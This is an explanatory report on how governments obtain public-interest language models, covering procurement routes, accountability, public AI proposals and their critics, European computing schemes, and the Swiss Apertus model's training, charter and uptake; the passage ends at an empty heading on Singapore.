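# Public-interest AI models and commercial vendors in democratic institutions

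## What is a public-interest model, and how can a government obtain one?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting what comes next in a text. It calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The calculation uses a very large set of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. During training, software works through a huge collection of writing and gradually adjusts the weights so that the predictions come closer to what people wrote. Developers then train the model on sample requests with good answers, so that it responds to an instruction instead of continuing it. Running the finished model is called inference.

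Public bodies use these models to draft letters and reports, translate, answer citizens' questions and search case files. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, mentions OpenAI's contracts with the US Department of Defense and its twelve-month agreement with the Australian government. Confidentiality clauses often hide the details of such deals, and Lu, Xu and colleagues assume that more exist than the public record shows.

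The most capable models, known as frontier models, come mostly from a small group of companies that are foreign to most governments, so some states have looked for an alternative. A public-interest model is one that public or non-profit bodies build or govern for stated public purposes, under rules the public can inspect. One example is Switzerland's Apertus, which was trained on a publicly funded supercomputer. A model built by a government may not meet this definition, and a government can also gain considerable control over a model without building one.

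### Degrees of openness

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access to the model. Customers usually send requests to the company's servers through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is a current example. Most leading AI companies work this way, according to *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung.

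Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 on October 29, 2026. The model uses about 49 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters to produce each token. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, describes the licence as a modified version of the permissive MIT licence that makes use free unless the user sells hosting of the model. Mistral also published a compressed version, with a detailed technical report to follow. A ministry that downloads these files can alter the model and test it as often as it likes, but it cannot tell from the weights which texts the model was trained on.

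A fully open model comes with its training data and training code as well, or with enough information to rebuild the data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, makes the best-known ones. The European Open Source AI Index records that Ai2 released and documented the training data for Olmo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model from December 2025, published its fine-tuning data and put the weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Ai2 went further with the five small research models in *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026), releasing 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, so that researchers can see when a given ability appeared. The largest model has only 2.7 billion parameters, so Olmicro is more a tool for studying models than one an agency would offer to citizens.

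The terms for open models are unsettled. Companies often call a model "open source" when they have published only the weights, which critics call open-washing, and Sieker and colleagues point to frameworks that list up to 16 components a developer could release. Openness also has drawbacks. Lu and colleagues warn that outsiders can retrain an open model for harmful purposes, and that a country that publishes its training data gives away whatever advantage the data gave its model. But a government that keeps its model closed has to do all the maintenance itself, without free help from outside developers.

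### Public, sovereign and open

Political debate tends to conflate four properties: openness, public ownership, sovereignty and service to the public interest. Sovereign AI is AI that a state can keep using and directing without the consent of another state or a foreign company. Sieker and colleagues similarly distinguish between what they call public attributes (such as openness), public functions and public control, and they argue that neither openness nor a good purpose is enough to make an infrastructure public. Actual cases also show that these properties can occur separately.

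Mistral trained Mistral Large 4 on European infrastructure and markets it as a foundation for "Sovereign AI". The label is partly justified, because an agency that has downloaded the weights can keep running them whatever the company does. But the model is still the product of a private company answerable to its owners. Sovereignty does not require openness either. In November 2025 France and Germany announced a partnership with Mistral and the German software company SAP, in which the system runs in European data centres under a board of European nationals. Its claim to sovereignty rests on the location of the data centres and the nationality of the board, neither of which requires anyone to publish training data.

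Ai2's Olmo models are open, but they are not publicly owned and not fully sovereign. Sieker and colleagues, writing about an earlier generation of Olmo, note that Ai2 trained the model on Google's computers and offered it through Google's cloud. A European agency using it through that cloud would have depended on an American company to keep the service running, even though the model was one of the most transparent in the world. Sieker and colleagues therefore rank Olmo below Alia, a Spanish model that the Barcelona Supercomputing Center developed on public machines.

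A government can also own a model without having sovereignty over it, which is easier to overlook. When Singapore began SEA-LION, a family of government-funded models for Southeast Asian languages, Meta's LLaMA-1 was the obvious starting point, but its licence ruled out commercial use. Had the team built on it, Singapore would have owned a model that it could not lawfully give to its own businesses, so the team trained the first version from scratch. The same problem arises with the hardware that models run on. Sieker and colleagues observe that even a state that spends heavily on its own data centres will still rely on the American company Nvidia for the processors.

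A state may also own a model and keep it secret, which Lu and colleagues treat as a legitimate way to protect intellectual property and security. Public ownership does not guarantee public benefit. They cite a legal chatbot that New York City developed for more than $600,000 and then shut down because its advice was unreliable. The chatbot was an application, not a model trained by the city, but the same point applies to models. SkillsFuture Singapore, a state agency for adult training, uses a model it purchased to analyse 30,000 customer cases every quarter. If the analysis improves the service, the public benefits from a model it does not own.

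A shorter essay on the OECD's AI policy site, also titled *Public AI*, criticises sovereign AI strategies that treat AI as a contest between nations and measure success by the number of chips a country acquires. A country can acquire many chips without giving the public any more say over AI.

### Six ways to get a model

Lu and colleagues order a government's options from buying, through hybrids, to building. Cost, required skill and control generally rise in that order. Several of them led work on SEA-LION or Apertus, so they write about building as people who chose it. The table adapts their scheme.

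| Route | Who holds the weights | Where the government's data goes | Who can change the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Supplier | To the supplier's servers with each request | Supplier |
| Dedicated private instance | Supplier, or the government under licence | To the agreed cloud or data centre | Supplier, though the version can stay fixed |
| Retrieval over a purchased model | Supplier, or the government under licence | Files stay in the government's database; retrieved passages go wherever the model runs | Supplier changes the model, government changes the files |
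| Fine-tuning a licensed model | Government, within the licence | Into a secure government environment | Government, within the licence |
| Fine-tuning an open model | Government | Into machines of the government's choosing | Government, except for the original training |
| Training from scratch | Government or its chosen institute | Into machines of the government's choosing | Government, at every stage |

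API access needs almost no hardware and is the quickest option to set up. The agency pays by the token, but its text leaves the government network and the supplier decides on prices and versions. Lu and colleagues estimate that large vendors replace or retire model versions within months to about a year. An agency that has tuned its instructions and checks to one version must therefore redo that work regularly. This adds to lock-in, which is dependence on a supplier that is costly and difficult to leave.

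A dedicated private instance is a copy of the model reserved for one customer, for example through Amazon's Bedrock service. The version does not change without warning, which matters to anyone who has to show later how a document was produced. This arrangement may be cheaper than paying by the token for heavy users, but more expensive for light users. How well it protects sensitive data depends on where the copy runs, which is set in the contract. Lu and colleagues write that the data never leaves a controlled environment, but this is too strong, because they also say that the instance can only "sometimes" sit inside a cloud area that the government has approved.

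Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies a model with relevant text for each request and leaves its weights unchanged. The agency first indexes its documents, usually by splitting them into passages and converting each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an official asks a question, a search program finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's and adds them to the request, with an instruction to answer from them. If the law changes, the agency can replace a document without retraining the model. The official can check the answer against the cited passage, although the model may still misread the text it receives.

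SkillsFuture Singapore uses a variant of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) that stores its cases as a graph of linked items, and Lu and colleagues report that it processes data 62.5 times faster as a result. They present RAG as a way to buy the model's reasoning while keeping the data in-house, provided that both the search and the inference run in a controlled environment. An agency that connects its database to an ordinary API sends the supplier the most relevant passages of its files with every question.

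Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on chosen data, to adapt it to a task, a language or a style. A government might continue the model's original form of training on a large body of text in a national language, or use a smaller set of example answers to teach it the tone of an official letter. Fine-tuning need not adjust every weight. A common technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each large table of weights *W* and trains a correction *BA*, the product of two narrow tables, so that the model runs on *W* + *BA*. For a table of 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, a correction of rank 16 requires training about 262,000 numbers instead of 67 million.

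A government's control over an adapted model depends heavily on which model it starts from. An agency can train a licensed proprietary model on its own sensitive files, but it may lose the use of the adapted version when the licence ends. With an open-weight model, it keeps the adapted weights and decides where they run. It still cannot inspect or undo the original training, because most models called open source release only their weights. The government therefore inherits any gaps or slants in the first developer's data and can only train against the ones it finds.

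Training from scratch removes that limit. The government, or an institute working for it, picks the data, decides how the model splits text into tokens (which affects how well it handles smaller languages) and sets the rules for its answers. It also takes on all the risk. Meta's training run for the largest version of Llama 3 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and faults in the chips or their memory caused more than half of them. Lu and colleagues add that money can buy hardware but not the software and experience needed to keep such a run going.

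SEA-LION has moved between these routes. For the first version, in 2023, the team trained two small models from scratch, mainly to learn how. By the second version, open models with permissive licences had appeared, and frontier models had grown beyond what a government team could match with the data it could lawfully use, so the team switched to retraining open models on Southeast Asian text. Retraining the 70-billion-parameter version took about 200 billion tokens and 76,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour of work by one AI chip). Apertus, a model of the same size trained from scratch, took about 15 trillion tokens and 6 million GPU-hours, close to eighty times as much computing time. For the fourth version, the Singapore team reduced the size to 27 billion parameters after users in the region reported that larger models cost too much to run.

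Lu and colleagues use "building" to include development by a ministry's own team, a public research institute, a state-owned company or a private firm over which the government has enough influence. A government can therefore choose building, the most demanding route, and end up with a model that a private company owns. Most governments follow several routes at once. Switzerland and Singapore, for example, don't require their agencies to use the national model, and both use commercial models for much routine work.

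### Accountability, and why institutions differ

People often defend control over a model as a way to make government more accountable, but testing that claim requires a definition of accountability. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gives a widely used one in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which is about the European Union, not AI. In its shortest form, accountability is "the obligation to explain and justify conduct". In full, it is a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In another paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, the loose sense in which people praise an official for being open and responsible.

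Suppose a benefits agency uses a language model to help decide claims and wrongly refuses one. The agency is the actor, and an administrative court is a forum if it can make the agency explain the refusal, question the explanation and overturn the decision. Publishing the model's weights would not by itself make the agency accountable, since nobody would have to examine them and the agency would not have to answer to anyone who did. Bovens argues that transparency in general gives forums information but is not enough for accountability. Control differs from both, since a ministry that owns its model can order changes to it in advance but may never have to explain those orders to anyone outside.

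Two further difficulties in Bovens's scheme apply to AI. The first is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that a forum cannot tell whom to blame. When a ministry uses a model, those contributors also include its developer, the company that installed it and whoever wrote its instructions. The traditional remedy in ministries is for the minister to answer to parliament for everything the department does. The second is the problem of many eyes, in which parliament, courts and auditors all demand explanations and judge by different standards. A ministry therefore needs a model whose use it can document for each of them.

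A parliament's position is different because ministers answer to it. If its staff prepare an inquiry using a model that the government runs, the ministry under scrutiny may be able to see their questions in the logs or change the system they rely on. A model that is fully sovereign for the state can therefore still leave the legislature dependent on the executive. Above all, a parliament needs separate access, with logs that only it can read.

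Courts also judge the government, and they must give reasons that the parties can challenge on appeal. A court that uses a model must therefore be able to reconstruct what the model contributed, which is hard if the supplier has since replaced that version. The model's output must also reflect the law that applies in that court. Lu and colleagues warn that general-purpose models may fall back on the legal assumptions of dominant foreign jurisdictions. Retrieval from the court's own statutes and case law can reduce this problem.

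Voters hold their representatives to account through elections, so every party, including those out of power, has to be able to trust the election office. During the 2024 US election, OpenAI set its own rules for political content, such as favouring authoritative sources. Lu and colleagues suggest that a government with a sovereign model could set its own rules for political neutrality instead. That may be an improvement for a ministry, but an election office would be replacing a company's rules with those of a government whose leaders are usually on the ballot. The office would therefore need a say over the model that neither the supplier nor the cabinet could override.

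## What do supporters of public AI propose, and what do critics object?

Public AI is a policy programme to provide computing power, data, models or access under public control, for public purposes and open to wide use. Its supporters agree that a few companies have too much control over AI, but disagree about what the state should do. Some want a government agency to train its own models. Others want the state to pay to run existing models, or to regulate AI companies much as the United States once regulated railways.

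### The main proposals

In a public option, the state offers a service alongside private ones, and private firms have to match its price and quality to keep their customers. The idea comes from American debates on health care. Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024), in *How public AI can strengthen democracy*, call for a federal agency of this kind, the Centers for AI Services, to train and maintain general-purpose models and offer them to all US consumers at a "reasonable and reliable cost". Congress would fund the agency. For scale, they point to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had 3,400 staff and a budget of $1.65 billion in 2023.

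The agency could rent computers from private companies and leave most specialised products to them. The government would still make the decisions that shape a model: which texts go into training, which answers the trainers reward, and whose interests come first when the agency limits harmful uses. The training data would be public-domain works, licensed content and data that citizens had agreed to share. Schneier's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* describes public AI as a counterbalance to corporate AI, not a replacement for it.

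Much would depend on who ran the agency. Sanders and colleagues warn against uprooting an essential technology every four to eight years, but they propose no independent board or protected budget to prevent it. They saw President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as a first step, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research programme, combines public provision with regulation. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Sitaraman and Pascal proposed that the federal government build its own data centres, train models on them, organise public data for training and hire engineers instead of contracting the work out. They did not estimate the cost. Congress, the courts, the press and an independent watchdog would oversee the system, which would be subject to strict privacy rules. The main users would be federal agencies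 and safety researchers, and Sitaraman and Pascal accept that the service might never open to commercial customers.

The regulatory half of the plan has three kinds of rule:

- Structural separation stops a company that provides essential infrastructure from also selling the services that run on it. American law once barred railways from owning coal companies, because a railway would favour its own coal. A company that rents out cloud computing could likewise not develop models.
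- Nondiscrimination rules make chip makers, cloud companies and model developers serve every customer on the same terms.
- Ownership rules limit foreign control of AI suppliers.

Sitaraman and Pascal expect the two halves of their proposal to support each other. An agency with its own engineers can judge what a vendor is offering, and in a competitive market it can choose among vendors when it has to buy.

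In the Bertelsmann Stiftung's programme, Sieker and colleagues want public funders to act on computing power, data and models together, with new public institutions to coordinate the work. Publicly funded computers would reserve time for research institutes and fully open projects. Public bodies would create high-quality datasets for anyone to use. For sensitive material, they would set up data commons, in which a trusted institution decides who may use the data and on what terms. Funding for models would go to small ones for particular tasks and to at least one "capstone" model, fully open and close to the frontier. Companies could also use these resources if they followed the programme's rules. Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) have since made the case to the European Union in *European Public AI*.

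In their essay for the OECD's site, Sieker and colleagues write that public AI should not aim to compete with commercial systems, but they also want the capstone model to come as near the frontier as possible. These aims are in tension, because such a model would have to compete on capability, which is the expensive part, even if it never competed for customers.

Other supporters focus on what happens after a model is trained. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Elkins, July 2025) summarises their argument, and *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller version. Ordinary open-source software costs almost nothing to copy and runs on any laptop, so people who download it can use and improve it. A large model, however, needs expensive chips every time it answers a question, and the company that runs it keeps the usage records that developers need to improve it.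 Tan and colleagues compare open models to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue has grown so large that readers must hire a private guide.

Some supporters of public AI argue that public money should pay for running, adapting and maintaining models as well as training them. Under their proposal, governments, national laboratories, universities and non-profits would host the models, and anyone could build on them. Private companies would make voluntary or legally required commitments on openness and safety.

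The Public AI Inference Utility already does part of this. This non-profit organisation pools donated computing time from several countries to offer free access to publicly built and sovereign models. It trains no models itself. Tan and colleagues describe it as the primary deployer of Apertus, which Swiss public money funded, so people without their own chips can use that model through it.

The Utility runs on donations, while Tan and colleagues argue for public funding. Sitaraman and Pascal call the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) "not truly public" because it also relies on contributions, in this case computing power from the dominant AI firms. Donors can stop giving at any time. That may be acceptable for a researcher or a curious citizen, but a benefits office that needs the model every working day would want a contract.

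### What governments have funded

The largest European schemes are new and mostly unbuilt. On December 2, 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. The French presidency's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes a research laboratory that pools public computing capacity with private investment. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that the laboratory will be non-profit and that private partners have pledged €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that initial funding is over €1 billion and that operations will start in the second quarter of 2027.

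The only figure for EFAI's computing power is 100 million GPU-hours a year, from a weak source. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) is an automated summary of another outlet's report. If the figure is right, EFAI could run about 11,400 chips around the clock, and each year it would have nearly 17 times the computing time that Apertus took. The summary also mentions research into new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, so EFAI may do valuable science for years without producing a language model that a ministry could use.

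The EU has a larger plan to build "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each. The Commission opened bidding for seven of them on July 30, 2026. In *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, McNeil (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the Commission is offering €10 billion and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors. Alina Maria Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, found that only about €1 billion of the total was committed. The Commission wants the sites running by the middle of 2028, according to Andrei Stan (2026) in *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație*. One gigafactory at full use would supply about 876 million GPU-hours a year, nearly nine times EFAI's reported share.

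Smaller public facilities are already open. The LUMI AI Factory, a partnership of six countries with its main base in Finland, is free for start-ups, small firms, researchers and public bodies, according to its *Accelerating European AI innovation for research and development activities* (2026). Its services are for research and development, so a public body can develop a tool there but will probably need other machines to run it for citizens every day. Tan and colleagues describe this gap.

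Public computing in the United States also leans towards research, and much of it relies on private suppliers. When Sitaraman and Pascal surveyed it in 2024, the NAIRR pilot was supporting a small number of non-profit projects. The Department of Energy had a plan, called FASST, to use its supercomputers and data for AI, and the president's 2025 budget requested $455 million for it. A contractor operated the Department of Defense's shared AI platform, launched in March 2021, on private cloud services. Tan and colleagues cite a newer example, the National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets researchers experiment on the internals of open-weight models without owning the hardware.

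### Can public money keep pace?

Critics say governments cannot spend enough to matter, and the European figures give them some support. Two thirds of the gigafactory money is supposed to come from private investors. An earlier European headline figure of €200 billion combined a €150 billion private pledge with €50 billion from the EU, according to Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?* (2026). McNeil quotes a June 2026 Commission report in which European public authorities are expected to "continue to rely on US AI providers".

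The American public option also looks small by today's standards. The seven planned gigafactories would cost €30 billion in total, or about $4.9 billion each. The annual budget that Sanders and colleagues had in mind would cover a third of the cost of one, with nothing left for staff.

Some critics deny that governments can run hard technical projects, and supporters often respond with historical examples. Sitaraman and Pascal cite the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and the internet, and Tan and colleagues add GPS and the Hubble telescope. These cases show that governments can run such projects, but they are weaker evidence about AI, because in most of them the state was the main funder and no private rival was spending more. Sanders and colleagues admit that the Webb space telescope ran billions of dollars over budget and decades late, though they add that private firms have such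 failures too.

A better reply is that public AI need not match private spending. Sitaraman and Pascal want it for things the market neglects, such as safety research, and they expect vendors to charge less once the government has an alternative. The case for safety research is plausible, since a public laboratory can do useful work on it without the largest model. Lower prices are still a hope, because a vendor will only cut its price if the public model is good enough for the customer to switch, and Sitaraman and Pascal give no example of this happening with AI. A public model can fall further behind on some tasks than on others and still be useful.

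There is some direct evidence that public computers can support leading models. Tan and colleagues point to LAION, a non-profit that trained open models on public supercomputers. Its CLAP model, which links sounds with text, had 14 million downloads a month in January 2026, compared with 6 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a popular small language model. But downloads measure use, not quality, and one of the paper's authors belongs to LAION. CLAP also costs much less to train than a frontier language model. Language models from non-profits had fewer downloads than Llama. EleutherAI's Pythia had 900,000 a month and Ai2's Olmo 3 7B had 170,000.

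Sieker and colleagues take encouragement from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model whose developers used less computing power than many American laboratories. This is evidence that a model's quality does not depend only on spending. But DeepSeek is a private company, and richer laboratories can adopt its methods and still spend more.

Tan and colleagues also argue that governments already spend heavily on AI through procurement and could attach public conditions to that money. This is the most practical of the replies because it needs no new budget, but they do not estimate how much money is involved.

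### Many small projects

Supporters largely concede critics' objection that national projects waste scarce computing power. Tan and colleagues list several European models for particular languages, including the Franco-English CroissantLLM, the Finnish FinGPT, the Swedish GPT-SW3 and the Italian Minerva. Public grants provided most of the computing power. The projects produced models that worked in their languages, but splitting the resources among so many projects left none with enough to build a frontier model.

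These projects made sense at the time because most successful language models concentrated on English and a few other widely used languages. Today, a country whose language is still poorly served can more cheaply retrain an existing open model, as Singapore did with later versions of SEA-LION. Separate language projects that each train a model from scratch are therefore harder to justify.

Supporters reply that Europe has started to pool its efforts, which is partly true. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, is developing fully open multilingual models and has more than 10 million GPU-hours on four public supercomputers. This is less impressive than it sounds because Apertus alone took about 6 million, although different chips make the figures only roughly comparable. OpenEuroLLM has so far released mainly small reference models, and Tan and colleagues call their quality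 "unremarkable" beside leading open-weight families such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

The computing hardware is also widely scattered. The think tank interface describes a network of EU-backed AI factories stretching from Barcelona to Sofia and from Athens to northern Finland, and it counted 76 expressions of interest in hosting a gigafactory when the EU planned only five. This does less harm than dividing the work among many projects, because one team can book time on several machines, as OpenEuroLLM does.

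More ambitious supporters want a joint institution. Tan and colleagues mention proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, and an "Airbus for AI", in which national public utilities would work together. EFAI is the closest so far. Seven governments have agreed to share computing time, which answers the objection in principle, but nobody can judge the results until the EFAI laboratory opens.

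### Regulation as an alternative

Some critics see no need for the state to build anything, because companies already offer good models cheaply or for free. Tan and colleagues reply that a company can withdraw what it offers. They cite a report that Meta would stop releasing open models after Llama 4, and Alibaba's decision in April 2026 to end free access to its programming tool Qwen Code. These cases support a narrower point. An agency that already holds a model's weights under a permanent licence can keep using that model and loses only the next version, though it would have to find or fund a replacement as the old one aged.

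Other critics accept that companies have too much power but would deal with it through law. Sanders and colleagues partly agree. They write that fast and strong regulation might remove the urgent need for public models, but in March 2024 they saw no prospect of it in the United States. Their doubt was about American politics rather than regulation itself, and it did not apply to the European Union, where the AI Act entered into force later that year.

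Tan and colleagues argue that regulation can prevent harm but does little to guarantee access. The Vanderbilt proposal suggests that this understates what regulation can do, since nondiscrimination rules exist to guarantee access. Sitaraman and Pascal also note that American utility law has long required companies to provide essential services. In response to the objection that such rules would slow innovation, they point to Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, which did its work while AT&T was a tightly regulated monopoly. They acknowledge in a footnote that others think competition would have produced more innovation. The example shows that regulation and invention can coexist, but not whether a government should regulate large AI companies or break them up.

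Regulation can achieve more when the supplier is domestic. The United States could forbid an American cloud company to develop models, but a small country can only set conditions for selling there, and a foreign company may respond by leaving. The case for public provision is therefore stronger in countries that import their AI, although most of them also have less money to spend on providing it. A country can both regulate vendors and provide public AI, and Sitaraman and Pascal want both.

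Critics also expect a public provider to be slow, wasteful and open to capture by private interests. Tan and colleagues respond by citing CERN and the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web. Both have good reputations, but neither runs a service that ministries depend on daily, so the comparison is more useful for a laboratory like EFAI than for an agency like the Centers for AI Services.

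### What a national label can hide

A scheme labelled national or European can still rely on private or foreign suppliers. Companies will bid to build the gigafactories, which will use American chips, as Alina Maria Stan points out. The five largest cloud providers in the EU, listed in the Commission report that McNeil quotes, are all American.

Another question is who will own what EFAI produces. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, supported the non-profit structure of an earlier EU plan for a Frontier AI Initiative, apparently EFAI's forerunner, because researchers could take risks without commercial pressure to release products. It also approved of handing successful projects over once "private capital can take over". If EFAI keeps that plan, governments could supply the computing time for models that companies later own and license back to them.

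In response to the point about chips, the European Commission says it expects steady demand from the gigafactories to encourage European chip design and, "in due course", manufacturing. It gives no date, and in the meantime the same demand will bring more orders to American chip makers.

Sieker and colleagues deal with the problem more directly. They rate each scheme on six levels, from a company's open-source component up to a system with public data, models and computers. The ratings make hidden suppliers easier to spot but do not replace them. Their demand that users of public computing power accept conditions could do more. A government could require, for example, that any model trained on its machines stay open after a company takes over the project. It would have to write that into the agreement before granting the computing time, because it could not withhold the time afterwards.

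## What have public bodies built themselves?

Switzerland has built the fullest example of a public-interest model so far. Two federal universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, released the model, Apertus, on September 2, 2025, together with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano. They trained it from scratch on a public supercomputer and published what others need to repeat the work. Public projects in Singapore, Portugal and Latin America start from models somebody else trained.

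### How the Swiss team built Apertus

According to EPFL's launch statement, *Apertus*, the project's two main funders were CSCS, which provided more than 10 million GPU-hours, and the ETH Board, which supervises the two universities. Companies also contributed, chiefly Swisscom, the country's largest telecommunications provider. Sanders and Schneier (2026) report in *Rewiring Democracy Now* that about 20 researchers spent most of their time on the project for six months and about 80 others helped.

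The supercomputer, called Alps, has about 11,000 Nvidia chips. Training the larger version of Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters, used 4,096 of the chips for three months, according to one of the three project leaders' slides, *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (Schlag, 2026). A smaller version, with 8 billion parameters, is better suited to individual users.

The team's technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), describes 15 trillion tokens of training data, mostly from web pages in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the text was not in English. Training began with a broad mix and moved in five stages towards better-written pages and more mathematics and computer code. The model can work in fewer languages than its training data contains. The team used only 149 of them to teach it to follow instructions, and Schlag describes it as able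 to converse in dozens.

Website owners can post a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, what they may copy. Developers who respect the file usually follow the version in place when the crawler visited. The Swiss team also applied later refusals to older copies. It checked the January 2025 robots.txt files of the million English and the million non-English domains that supplied the most text. If a site was blocking AI crawlers by then, the team deleted the blocked pages from collections going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens.

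The team still missed some refusals. It checked only the largest domains and treated a site without an available robots.txt file as consenting. It also didn't protect authors whose work someone else had copied onto a site that allowed crawling. But Sanders and Schneier know of no other developer that does as much to honor refusals.

The protection of personal data was much narrower. EPFL announced that the team had removed personal data before training, but the program that did this searched only for e-mail addresses, IP addresses (which identify computers online) and international bank account numbers, and replaced each with a marker. It did not look for names, home addresses or medical details, and the team left mathematical text and code unfiltered because the search produced too many false alarms there. The names of people mentioned on public web pages may therefore be in the training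 data.

The Apertus team also tried to keep the model from reproducing its training text word for word. Ordinary training corrects a model's prediction for every token. The team used a method called Goldfish loss, which skips some tokens (about 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion), so the model doesn't learn the exact wording at those points and tends to diverge from the original when it starts to reproduce a passage. To test this, the team added passages from old books to the training data, repeating some up to 128 times. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that the method strongly suppressed word-for-word recall, even of the passages repeated most often.

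The team published the weights, intermediate copies of the model, the training code, and scripts that rebuild the training data. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and change the model, including for profit.

### The Swiss AI Charter

A model trained on web text also needs rules for answering politically or morally disputed questions. The Apertus team wrote the Swiss AI Charter for this purpose. Its eleven articles cover topics including accuracy, preventing harm, personal autonomy and keeping humans in control. The team then used other AI models to train Apertus to follow the charter.

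For each disputed question, Apertus wrote ten reference answers. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, received the charter and rated answers from 1 to 9 for how well they followed it. The training method converted these ratings into ranks:

rank of an answer = (number of reference answers rated no higher than it) ÷ 10

An answer rated at least as highly as eight of the ten had a rank of 0.8. Training made the model more likely to give high-ranking answers and less likely to give low-ranking ones, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier version. For undisputed questions, the team used a ready-made scoring model built on Meta's Llama.

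Commercial models therefore helped shape the behaviour of a public one, and any slant in how Qwen applied the charter could have passed into Apertus. According to Schlag, by May 2026 the team was using several open-weight models as judges, still without direct human feedback. Using several judges makes Apertus less dependent on one model's slant, though the judges may have some slants in common.

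The public played a small part in the charter. The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents after writing it, and about 88% of them passed an attention check. Excluding neutral answers, 97.3% of responses on average supported the principles, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues conclude that the charter captures shared Swiss values.

That conclusion is too strong. Few people would object to a chatbot that writes clearly, checks its facts and avoids harm. The respondents ranked facts and sound reasoning as most important and collective decision-making, one of the more distinctively Swiss principles, fairly low. They also judged only the principles, and people who agree on a principle can still disagree about how a model should apply it to immigration or taxes.

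### Version 1.5 and the plan for 2.0

The three institutions released Apertus 1.5 on July 24, 2026. It accepts images and sound as well as text. CSCS (2026) reports that it reasons better, follows instructions more closely and works better with other software. The team also offers 16 compact models, called Apertus Mini, for cheaper hardware.

Apertus 1.5 is version 1.0 with further training. The model card *Apertus v1.5 8B*, Swiss AI's documentation for users, lists another 4 trillion training tokens for the small version and 2 trillion for the large one. The new models can take in about 262,000 tokens at once, four times as many as before. The licence is still Apache 2.0, but anyone who downloads version 1.5 must also accept a usage policy and share an e-mail address. The team released the weights before the technical report and the copies saved during training, so at first outsiders had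 less to inspect than with version 1.0.

According to the model card, the team handles requests to delete personal data by updating its data filters, publishing new weights at least twice a year and advising users to replace their copy every six months. That advice creates a conflict for a court or benefits office that needs the old version as a record. It is also doubtful how much a new release deletes, because version 1.5 began from the weights of version 1.0, and filtering the newly added text does not by itself erase personal data already encoded in those weights.

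In May 2026 Schlag promised Apertus 2.0 for later that year, with up to ten times as many parameters at the same running cost. The project's roadmap now schedules it for 2027, a Swiss journalist reports in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026). A larger model can cost the same to run if it uses only some of its parameters for each token, as Mistral Large 4 does. Hernández-Cano and colleagues mention this design as an option for future versions of Apertus.

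### Who uses Apertus?

In its first year, Apertus passed four million downloads on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, up from 1.8 million at the end of 2025. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the project's work with outside developers, knows of at least 70 deployments by other organisations and more than a hundred models adapted from Apertus.

The gap is so wide because a download shows only that a computer fetched some files. A server that fetches the model every time it restarts adds to the count each time, and so does a student who tries it once and deletes it. Downloads can also understate use, since a ministry can download the model once and serve thousands of officials, and people who reach Apertus through Swisscom or the Public AI Inference Utility download nothing. The 70 deployments are a better measure, but still a minimum, because the licence does not require users to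 report them. The figure is also a poor measure of scale, since one deployment may be a small trial and another a daily service.

The clearest case of government use is in the canton of Ticino, which translates administrative documents with Apertus. The Basel news site Bajour runs the model on its own machines to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians whose actions contradict their earlier statements. EPFL researchers have used it as a base for medical models, and CSCS offers it to Swiss academics through an API.

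Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested Apertus in a search tool that answers residents' questions about the city, but told Ibrahim that it had not yet used the model in client projects because it did not seem ready. Lavrovsky replies to such criticism that Apertus is a foundation for others to adapt and was never meant to rival ChatGPT. That is a fair description of the aim, but Apertus is only worth its cost if enough people build on it, and 70 known deployments is a modest start.

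### Why Singapore stopped training from scratch

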